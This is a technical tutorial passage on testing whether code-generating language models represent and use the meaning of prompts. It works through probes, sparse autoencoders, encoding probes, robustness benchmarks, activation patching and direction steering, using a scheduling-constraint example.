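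Sharma and colleagues also edited the code without changing what it does and measured how much the clusters' membership changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. The average was 0.288, with about 0.33 for renaming variables and up to 0.47 for reordering statements. They consider the clusters robust, but at 0.47 the old and new clusters shared only about half of their combined members, so the code's form still had a considerable effect.

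The choice of $K = 350$ was a judgement call, because the usual test showed no clear best value. K-means also tends to produce round clusters and can split or merge groups of other shapes. A language model named most of the clusters, and a human reviewer found 95.8% of its labels acceptable after the prompt was improved. But people readily find themes in arbitrary groups, as the annotators in the BERT study did, so the labelling should include some random groups as a control.

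Clustering can also track a decoder as it generates an answer. Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoTrace*, recorded the vectors of Phi-4, a decoder-only model, while it worked on problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They sorted the vectors from one middle layer into 50 clusters and had GPT-4o label each cluster from 50 of its tokens, each shown with 15 tokens of context on either side. They could then describe a whole answer by the share of its tokens in each cluster.

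A team could compare the programs for prompts A and B in the same way, which would show whether the decoder went through similar steps. The share of tokens in each cluster would barely differ between A and C, though. If the program has 300 tokens and only the inequality sign moves to another cluster, two of the shares change by a third of a percentage point each. To catch that difference, the team would need to look at that token's cluster separately.

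### Sparse autoencoders

A model can represent more concepts than its vectors have coordinates by giving the concepts overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. A single coordinate may then respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a very large collection:

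1. It multiplies the vector $x$ by a learned matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, $a$.
2. It sets every number below a learned threshold to zero, so that only a few features remain active.
3. It multiplies $a$ by a second learned matrix to get $\hat x$, an approximation of the original vector.

Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert a\rVert_0$ is the number of active features and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalise them. PCA's directions must be at right angles to each other, and there can be no more of them than coordinates. A sparse autoencoder has neither limit. It trains without labels, but the analyst needs labels to find out which features track meaning.

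In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for features that predict whether a program will be correct. They gave Gemma 2 2B short Python problems and took its vectors at the last prompt token, before it wrote any code. The best feature for predicting incorrect programs had an F1 score of 0.821, compared with 0.504 for the best feature for predicting correct ones. They concluded that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no corresponding representation of correctness.

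That conclusion looks too strong. Both features had an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. F1 also depends on how common the predicted outcome is. If 70% of the programs were incorrect, labeling every program incorrect would give an F1 of 0.82. The feature for correct programs responded to formatting, so it often misclassified tidy but wrong code as correct. Sparse features, like principal components, can track form instead of meaning.

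Vasson and colleagues compared sparse features directly with ordinary probes:

| What the classifier uses | AUROC for variable roles | Original ranked above edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 0.906–0.913 | 81–88% |
| Vector rebuilt by the autoencoder | 0.857–0.881 | 74–78% |
| 64 best features | 0.853–0.878 | 72–75% |
| Single best feature | 0.722–0.782 | 62–71% |

A role usually depends on several features, so reading only one misses much of the information about it. The rebuilt vectors also did worse than the originals, so the autoencoders had lost some of the relevant information. This is probably because the training loss includes squared error, which barely rises when a property with little variance is dropped. Sparse autoencoders can therefore favour large differences, as PCA does.

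For the scheduling prompts, the team would look for a feature that is active whenever job 2 must start first, however the prompt is worded. With so many features to choose from, a small prompt set will produce false matches. If 16,000 features turned on or off at random for each of twelve prompts, about eight would perfectly separate two groups of six. The team should choose the feature using some problems and test it on others. The team also needs an autoencoder trained on the same layer of the same model. Researchers have published autoencoders for general models such as Gemma and Llama, but a team with its own fine-tuned CodeT5 would probably have to train one.

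### Predicting the vectors from the labels

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, turn the probe around. Their encoding probe uses known properties of the input to predict the model's vector. They fit a linear regression with all the properties and measure the share of variance it leaves unexplained on new data. Then they leave out one property, fit the regression again and see how much worse it gets:

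$$\text{contribution of }f=U_{\text{without }f}-U_{\text{all}},$$

where $U$ is the unexplained share. All the contributions are on the same scale, which isn't true of the accuracies of ordinary probes.

The difference was clear in wav2vec2, a speech model. An ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but leaving out the features that describe speech sounds damaged the encoding probe's predictions more than leaving out the speaker's identity. The top layers of a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers showed the opposite pattern. Ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds there, although those sounds explained almost none of the variance.

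For a perfectly crossed prompt set, the contribution of meaning should be close to its $R^2$, so the method adds little. It becomes useful when the set is uneven. For example, if tardiness prompts are longer than makespan prompts, a simple $R^2$ for the objective includes any effect of length. Adding the token count to the encoding probe limits the objective's contribution to the variance that length can't explain. Adding word counts provides a similar check on vocabulary.

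To test the precedence rule, the regression inputs should include the word ("before" or "after"), which job comes first in the sentence, and which job must start first. Swapping the job numbers makes these three labels uncorrelated, so the regression can separate their effects. The third label needs its own input because it isn't a linear function of the other two.

Encoding probes can underrate properties that overlap. If length and objective are closely related, leaving out either one barely reduces the variance explained, because the other can replace it. Shen and colleagues therefore also leave out pairs of feature sets. They warn that a richer description of a property can explain more variance, so comparing one number for length with 300 numbers for vocabulary isn't entirely fair. The regression is also linear, so it may miss nonlinear relationships.

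### Choosing between the methods

For the scheduling model, a linear probe for the precedence rule, tested on held-out problems and a held-out wording style, is the best test of whether the vectors contain meaning. If they do, $R^2$ or an encoding probe can measure how much of their variance the meaning explains. The other methods are more useful for exploring, or when differences in meaning are a matter of degree. All of these methods only analyze the vectors, so none can show that the model uses the meaning when it writes a program.

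| Method | Labels needed | Cost | Claim it can support | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | None to run; meaning and wording to interpret the plot | Very low | Meaning dominates | Hides properties with little variance |
| Trained probe | The property, for training and test prompts | Low, but needs many labelled problems | Meaning is present | Memorises examples or reads a correlated property |
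| Representational similarity analysis | A distance in meaning for every pair | Low, unless programs must run to measure meaning | Meaning dominates; present, if limited to pairs with different wording | Follows the property with the most variance, or relies on a poor measure of meaning |
| Clustering in the full space | None to run; meaning and wording to interpret the groups | Low for prompts, moderate for millions of tokens | Meaning dominates | Depends on the number of clusters and on how people name them |
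| Sparse autoencoder | None to train; the property to select features | High, unless one already exists for the model | Meaning is present | Loses information, splits a property across features or offers false matches |
| Encoding probe | Every property that might matter | Low to moderate | Meaning dominates, after allowing for other properties | Omits a relevant property or underrates overlapping ones |

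## Testing whether the model uses the meaning it represents

Analyzing the encoder's vectors alone cannot show that the decoder uses the meaning they represent. Each encoder vector $z_i$ affects the decoder only through the keys $W_Kz_i$ and the values $W_Vz_i$. If the meaning lay along a direction $u$ with $W_Ku=0$ and $W_Vu=0$ in every decoder layer, moving the vectors along $u$ would leave every key and value unchanged, and the model would generate the same program. Another model could have the same encoder but a decoder that depends heavily on $u$. Both models would give the same encoder plot, probe accuracy and clusters. Telling them apart requires examining the programs they generate, or changing the vectors and checking whether the programs change.

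### Scoring the programs in pairs

The simplest test is to generate a program for every prompt in the crossed set and run each one on data files where the wrong precedence rule gives a different optimum.

The success rate on individual prompts can mislead, because a model that always puts job 2 first, whatever the rule, gets half of them right, including every paraphrase of prompt A. The prompts can instead be scored in pairs that differ only in "before" and "after", with a pair counted only when both programs are correct. This model then scores 0%, and one that picks the inequality sign at random scores about 25%.

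The invented figures below are for two models, P and Q. Each model gets 50 such pairs in each of three wording styles.

| Invented result | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette for meaning in the PCA plane | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Silhouette for wording in the PCA plane | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Correct programs: terse, workshop, textbook | 96%, 58%, 61% | 97%, 95%, 96% |
| Pairs with both correct: terse, workshop, textbook | 94%, 32%, 36% | 94%, 92%, 94% |

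Model P produces the plot a team would hope for, with prompts grouped by which job goes first, regardless of style. Yet outside the terse style, its programs are correct little more often than chance. This could happen if fine-tuning on terse prompts trained the decoder to read the order from a single token's vector, such as the one at "before", while the plot shows an average over all the tokens. Model Q's plot groups prompts only by wording style, but its programs are nearly always correct. It must be using the rule, because nothing else in the prompt determines which way the inequality should point.

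The team should read P's failed programs before blaming the precedence rule. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changing individual words in coding prompts made success collapse because models copied the altered words into the code, which then didn't run. Models also fail at problems they have read correctly. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 83 programming-contest problems. Giving the models an expert's explanation of the right algorithm raised average success only from 23.2% to 37.7%. An expert also checked 22 explanations written by two of the models and found that only one got crucial details of the task wrong or left them out. For the scheduling prompts, it is therefore worth recording separately whether the inequality points the right way and whether the program runs.

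### What rewording does to code models

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is an early benchmark for this kind of test. It applies more than 30 kinds of edit, all meant to preserve meaning, to problem descriptions, function names and half-finished code. In one case, the model InCoder-6B had to write code that checks whether all the numbers in a list are different, and it correctly compared two lengths with "==". After the researchers translated the description into another language and back, the model wrote "!=" instead.

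Their main score counts a problem as solved only if the model succeeds on every edited version. CodeGen-16B-mono solved 30.5% of the original HumanEval problems, but only 12.8% under all the edits to the description. This standard is harsh because it covers five random variants of each of ten kinds of edit. A model with an independent 1% chance of failing on each of those 50 versions would lose about 40% of its successes. Some edits also changed the task. Most of the annotators judged the meaning fully preserved in only 90% of the sampled pairs.

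Newer models cope better, but not perfectly. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, replaced precise words with vaguer ones, such as "sort" with "arrange", and tested ten models:

| Model and benchmark | Original | Vaguer words | Typos | One requirement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, HumanEval | 96.3% | 89.0% | 93.3% | 86.6% |
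| Claude Sonnet 4, HumanEval | 95.7% | 89.0% | 95.7% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, LiveCodeBench | 52.5% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, LiveCodeBench | 51.1% | 49.9% | 50.7% | 49.6% |

LiveCodeBench collects contest problems with long descriptions. The researchers attribute its stability to the sample inputs and outputs in each problem, which a model can use to work out what the text leaves vague. The scheduling prompts contain no worked samples, so they are more like HumanEval in this respect.

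The average can also stay stable while many individual results change. In a companion paper, *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026), edits to LiveCodeBench prompts repaired almost as many programs as they broke, a ratio of 0.99. On HumanEval the ratio was 0.40. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) searches for rewordings that turn wrong programs into correct ones. A team should therefore count both repairs and breakages. If a model fails on a different set of problems whenever the wording changes, it is not tracking meaning reliably, even if its average stays the same.

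Prompt C differs from A by a small change of meaning, and changes of this kind seem to cause more trouble than paraphrases do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, altered one piece of logic in each reference solution and had a language model rewrite the prompt to match, keeping it as close to the original as possible. As a control, they reworded the original prompts without changing the task. They measured the relative drop in accuracy, $1-\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}/\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}$, or zero if accuracy rose, and averaged it over models:

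| Benchmark | Reworded, same meaning | Similar words, new meaning |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (short Python tasks) | 0.000 | 0.118 |
| BigCodeBench (tasks that use many software libraries) | 0.054 | 0.459 |

Programmers who reviewed the altered problems rated 11% of them harder than the originals and 10% easier, so added difficulty probably doesn't explain the larger drop on BigCodeBench. But the models may be less familiar with the altered tasks, which could also explain the drop, and the researchers don't rule this out.

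They multiplied the relative drop by the similarity between the model's answers and the original solutions, so a model that keeps writing the old program for a new problem gets a high score. Supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy on held-out original tasks from 25.9% to 27.6%, but it also raised this score from 0.072 to 0.182. Reinforcement learning with a reward for working code gave 26.8% accuracy and a score of 0.080. The scheduling model also learned from reference programs by supervised training, so it most needs testing on one-word changes of meaning.

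Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, tested constraint programming itself. They took 11 well-known problems, changed the story around each one, and then added a distracting sentence. These are the numbers of problems for which each model produced a formulation that they judged correct by hand:

| Model | Original | New story | New story and distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
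| Claude 4 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

In one problem, a factory must build a given number of cars of each type. When the cars became knapsacks, all three models replaced the separate numbers with a single total. The original description is no clearer about this, so the models may have relied on having seen the car problem before. The last column is weaker evidence because several distractions ask the model to maximise something. That arguably changes which programs are correct, and Pellegrino and Mauro acknowledge that they can't guarantee equivalence.

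Success rates don't show how much rewording a model can tolerate. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) measures this by giving a model variants of a prompt, in order of their distance from the original, until the generated program's behaviour changes. In tests of four older models, tolerance was lower for complex tasks. The method compares each program with the model's own earlier one, so a model that keeps making the same mistake counts as robust. With a crossed set, the program's behaviour should stay the same under long paraphrases but change at the smallest edit that reverses the rule.

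### Filling in a masked operator

In *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023) had already used a paired score with models that fill in missing tokens. They hid the comparison operator in a Java condition and asked the model to restore it. Then they swapped the "then" and "else" blocks, so "==" had to become "!=" to keep the program's behavior the same. In a second test, they swapped the two sides of the comparison, so "<" had to become ">".

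GraphCodeBERT, an encoder trained on code, got both versions right for 65.19% of the block swaps and 90.66% of the side swaps. RoBERTa, a similar model trained on ordinary text, got both right for 1.88% and 10.40%. Always choosing the most common operator would score zero. When neither version of the condition had appeared in the training data, GraphCodeBERT still got both right in 53.11% of the block swaps, compared with 84.90% when both had appeared. Having seen the conditions in training helped a great deal, but it can't account for all of the model's success.

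The later *RepoReasoner* (2026) found that models still predict a program's output less accurately when its code is rewritten without changing the logic. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to 58.8% for GPT-4.1-Mini and from 50.8% to 42.0% for Qwen-2.5-14B.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies vectors from one run of the model into another. For prompts A and C, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the encoder on both prompts and save the vectors.
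2. Give the decoder the same unfinished program each time, stopping just before the inequality sign in `start[2] < start[4]`.
3. Compute $d=\log p(\text{<})-\log p(\text{>})$ for each prompt. It should be positive for A and negative for C.
4. Run the decoder on A's vectors again, but replace those at chosen positions with the vectors from the same positions in C.
5. Compute the effect of the patch,

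$$e=\frac{d_A-d_{\text{patched}}}{d_A-d_C}.$$

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the decoder responded just as it does to C. For example, if $d_A=4$, $d_C=-4$ and patching the position of "before" gives $d=-2$, the effect is 0.75.

Swapping all the encoder vectors is useful only for checking the software, because a full swap must reproduce the output for C. Swapping the vectors at a few positions at a time shows which positions give the decoder the order of the jobs.

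A change of sign doesn't show that the patch transferred the meaning, because the vector at "after" might carry only the word. To check, the team can replace the vector at "before" in A with the one at "after" in "Job 4 must start after job 2", which means the same as A. If the decoder still prefers "<", the vector probably carries the order of the jobs. If it switches to ">", the decoder is taking the word from that position and combining it with the job numbers from elsewhere.

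After a successful patch, the team should let the model finish the program, then run the finished program. Only the precedence constraint should change. If the program has also lost its objective, that suggests the patch did wider damage.

In a decoder-only model, the team replaces the states of the chosen prompt tokens at one layer, and the later layers then recompute the rest. This patching requires prompts whose tokens line up, so it works for A and C but not for A and B.

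### Adding and removing a direction

A patch transfers every difference between two vectors, so to test one property across wording styles, the team can instead move the vectors along a single direction.

1. In two of the three wording styles, average the vectors of the prompts in which the lower-numbered job starts first, and subtract the average for the others. Call the difference $\delta$ and the unit vector along it $u$.
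2. Take new problems in the third style. Subtract $\delta$ from every token vector if the lower-numbered job should start first, and add it otherwise.
3. Generate the programs and count how many now have the opposite order and are otherwise correct.
4. In a separate run, remove the direction instead by replacing each vector $z$ with $z-((z-\mu)\cdot u)\,u$, where $\mu$ is the average token vector. All the vectors then have the same position along $u$.

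If the decoder relies on this direction, removing it should lower the score for pairs to 25% or less while the objective and the other constraints stay correct. If the score doesn't fall, the model may still be using the meaning from a second copy in another direction.

Adding the same shift to every token can also be too weak. If two 20-token prompts differ in only one token's vector, that vector differs by $20\delta$. The uniform shift moves it by only $\delta$, so a decoder that attends to that position gets a twentieth of the usual signal. Estimating the direction from the rule's tokens, and shifting only those tokens, avoids this problem.

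A principal component can be tested the same way, by comparing shifts along it with shifts of equal length along a probe's direction and a random direction. If a shift along the first component leaves the inequality unchanged but one along the probe's direction reverses it, the component is not the axis the decoder uses for the order of the jobs. The random direction shows how often any shift of that size reverses the inequality. It is a weak control, because in 1,024 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.03 with $u$. A stronger control is the difference between the averages for two wording styles, scaled to the same length.

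A probe's weights can be a poor direction to push along, as the weak control in Qwen3 14B showed. Suppose a vector has coordinates $(m+n, n)$, where $m is the meaning and $n$ is noise. The weights $(1,-1)$ recover $m$ exactly. But a change of meaning moves the vector along $(1,0)$, so pushing along the weights also changes the second coordinate, which meaning never affects. The difference between the average vectors for two meanings points along $(1,0)$ if the noise has the same average for both.

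Some pushes merely make the token ">" more likely. The team can detect this with a second unfinished program that names job 4 first, as in `start[4] > start[2]`. A push that changes the meaning should turn "<" into ">" in the original program and ">" into "<" in the second. A push that only favours ">" would make that token more likely in both programs.

### Pushing vectors where the model never goes

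Training shapes the decoder's response only to vectors that occur in practice. A large enough change to a vector moves it outside the range the decoder was trained on, and even a small change can. The generated program may then change for reasons that never apply to real prompts.

Consider a model whose encoder vectors are always $(1,0)$ for one meaning and $(-1,0)$ for the other. The decoder ignores the first coordinate. It writes ">" if the second is below −0.5 and "<" otherwise, so for real prompts it always writes "<". Now take the direction $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and replace the first vector's component along $u$ with the second's. The result is

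$$(1,0)-\sqrt2\,u=(0,-1),$$

and the decoder writes ">". The intervention seems to show that the model uses the meaning, although it has never done so. Running the programs would reveal the error at once, because the score for pairs is zero. So would a look at the second coordinate, which is 0 for every real prompt and −1 after the change.

It is safer to keep shifts no longer than the usual difference between the two meanings. The team can also compare each altered vector's distance to its nearest real neighbour with the distances between real vectors. Patching uses vectors that the encoder produced, but it can still combine them in ways that no prompt would produce.

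### A model trained on robot programs

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024, first posted in 2023) comes closest to a full study of meaning in a code-generating model. Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter decoder-only transformer from scratch on 500,000 short programs in Karel, a teaching language that steers a robot around a grid. Each program consists of six to ten operations, such as moving forward or turning left, and is preceded by five pairs of starting and finishing grids. The model learns to predict the next token of the whole text, which doesn't include the grids between start and finish.

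By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of 10,000 new specifications. For the first half of training, its accuracy stayed near 10% and its programs were repetitive. Its programs then became more varied and its accuracy rose to 25%. In the last quarter of training, accuracy climbed above 90%.

Jin and Rinard trained probes on the model's state after each operation, averaged over layers, to predict which way the robot then faced, how far it had moved from its start and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. Over the second half of training, the probes' combined accuracy rose along with the share of correct programs, with an $R^2$ of 0.90 for linear probes, 0.89 for 1-layer networks and 0.82 for 2-layer networks. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they come from about ten snapshots of one training run, and any two quantities that rise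 steadily together will correlate strongly.

The probes could also predict the robot's situation after operations the model hadn't yet written. Two steps ahead, the 2-layer probe scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for assuming nothing would change. One step ahead, it scored 79.2%, below the 83.9% for the same assumption, so the evidence that the model plans ahead is weak.

A probe with enough capacity might itself interpret the program. If the model's states only list the operations so far, the probe could learn what each one does and work out where the robot is. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the rules of the language but kept the model's states the same. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In another, all five operations get new effects, such as "turn right" moving the robot forward. They ran the same programs under the new rules and trained new probes to predict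 the resulting situations from the original states. If those states only list the operations, the new probes should do as well as the original ones.

| Probe | Original rules | Left and right swapped | All operations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| 1-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 2-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse under the new rules, which suggests that the model's states contain some information about the robot's actual situation. The middle column is the fairest comparison, because swapping left and right makes the language no harder to interpret. When all the operations change, four of the five turn the robot, up from two, so part of that drop may come from a harder task. With the swap, the linear probe lost 5.9 points and the 2-layer network only 1.7, so a strong probe can evidently do much of the interpreting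 itself.

This experiment separates what the model encodes from what the probe learns, but it doesn't test whether the model uses what it encodes, because it never alters the model's states. A test of use would change a state so that the probe's output changes from "facing north" to "facing east", then check whether the model writes different turns. Jin and Rinard cite a similar 2023 study of the board game Othello, in which Li and colleagues edited a model's internal representation of the board and found that its later output fitted the edited position.

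Their control doesn't transfer directly to a single precedence rule, because swapping the meanings of "before" and "after" reverses every label, and a probe can match that by reversing its weights. The control would need a property that depends on several rules together, such as which of five jobs can start first.

### When the tests disagree

The strongest evidence that a model uses the distinction is that it writes correct programs for both members of each pair in every wording. A poor plot or a failed probe doesn't outweigh this evidence. The other tests help explain why the programs succeed or fail. In the table, "probe" means accuracy on a held-out wording style and new problems, and "intervention" means that changing the vectors changed the program as the new meaning requires, while the controls did not.

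| Plot groups by meaning | Probe | Intervention | Programs | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Works | Works | Correct in all wordings | The model represents the meaning and uses it | Try new kinds of rule |
| No | Works | Works | Correct in all wordings | Meaning has little variance, as in model Q | Find the component that carries it |
| Yes | Works | Fails | Correct in all wordings | The decoder uses another direction or a second copy | Patch whole positions and other layers |
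| No | Fails | Fails | Correct in all wordings | The probe misses a nonlinear or scattered code | Patch the whole rule; try a stronger probe with controls |
| Yes | Works | Fails in new wordings | Correct only in familiar wordings | The decoder doesn't use what the encoder provides, as may happen in model P | Fine-tune on more varied wording |
| Yes | Works | Works | Often wrong | The model uses the rule but makes other mistakes | Score the inequality separately from the rest |
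| Yes | Fails | Fails | Wrong when one word changes | Vocabulary, length or source produces the clusters | Compare with word counts and the untuned model |
| No | Fails | Works | Wrong when one word changes | The push took the vectors outside their normal range | Shorten the push and compare with real vectors |
| No | Fails | Fails | Wrong when one word changes | There is no sign that the model tracks this distinction | Check the labels, then retrain |
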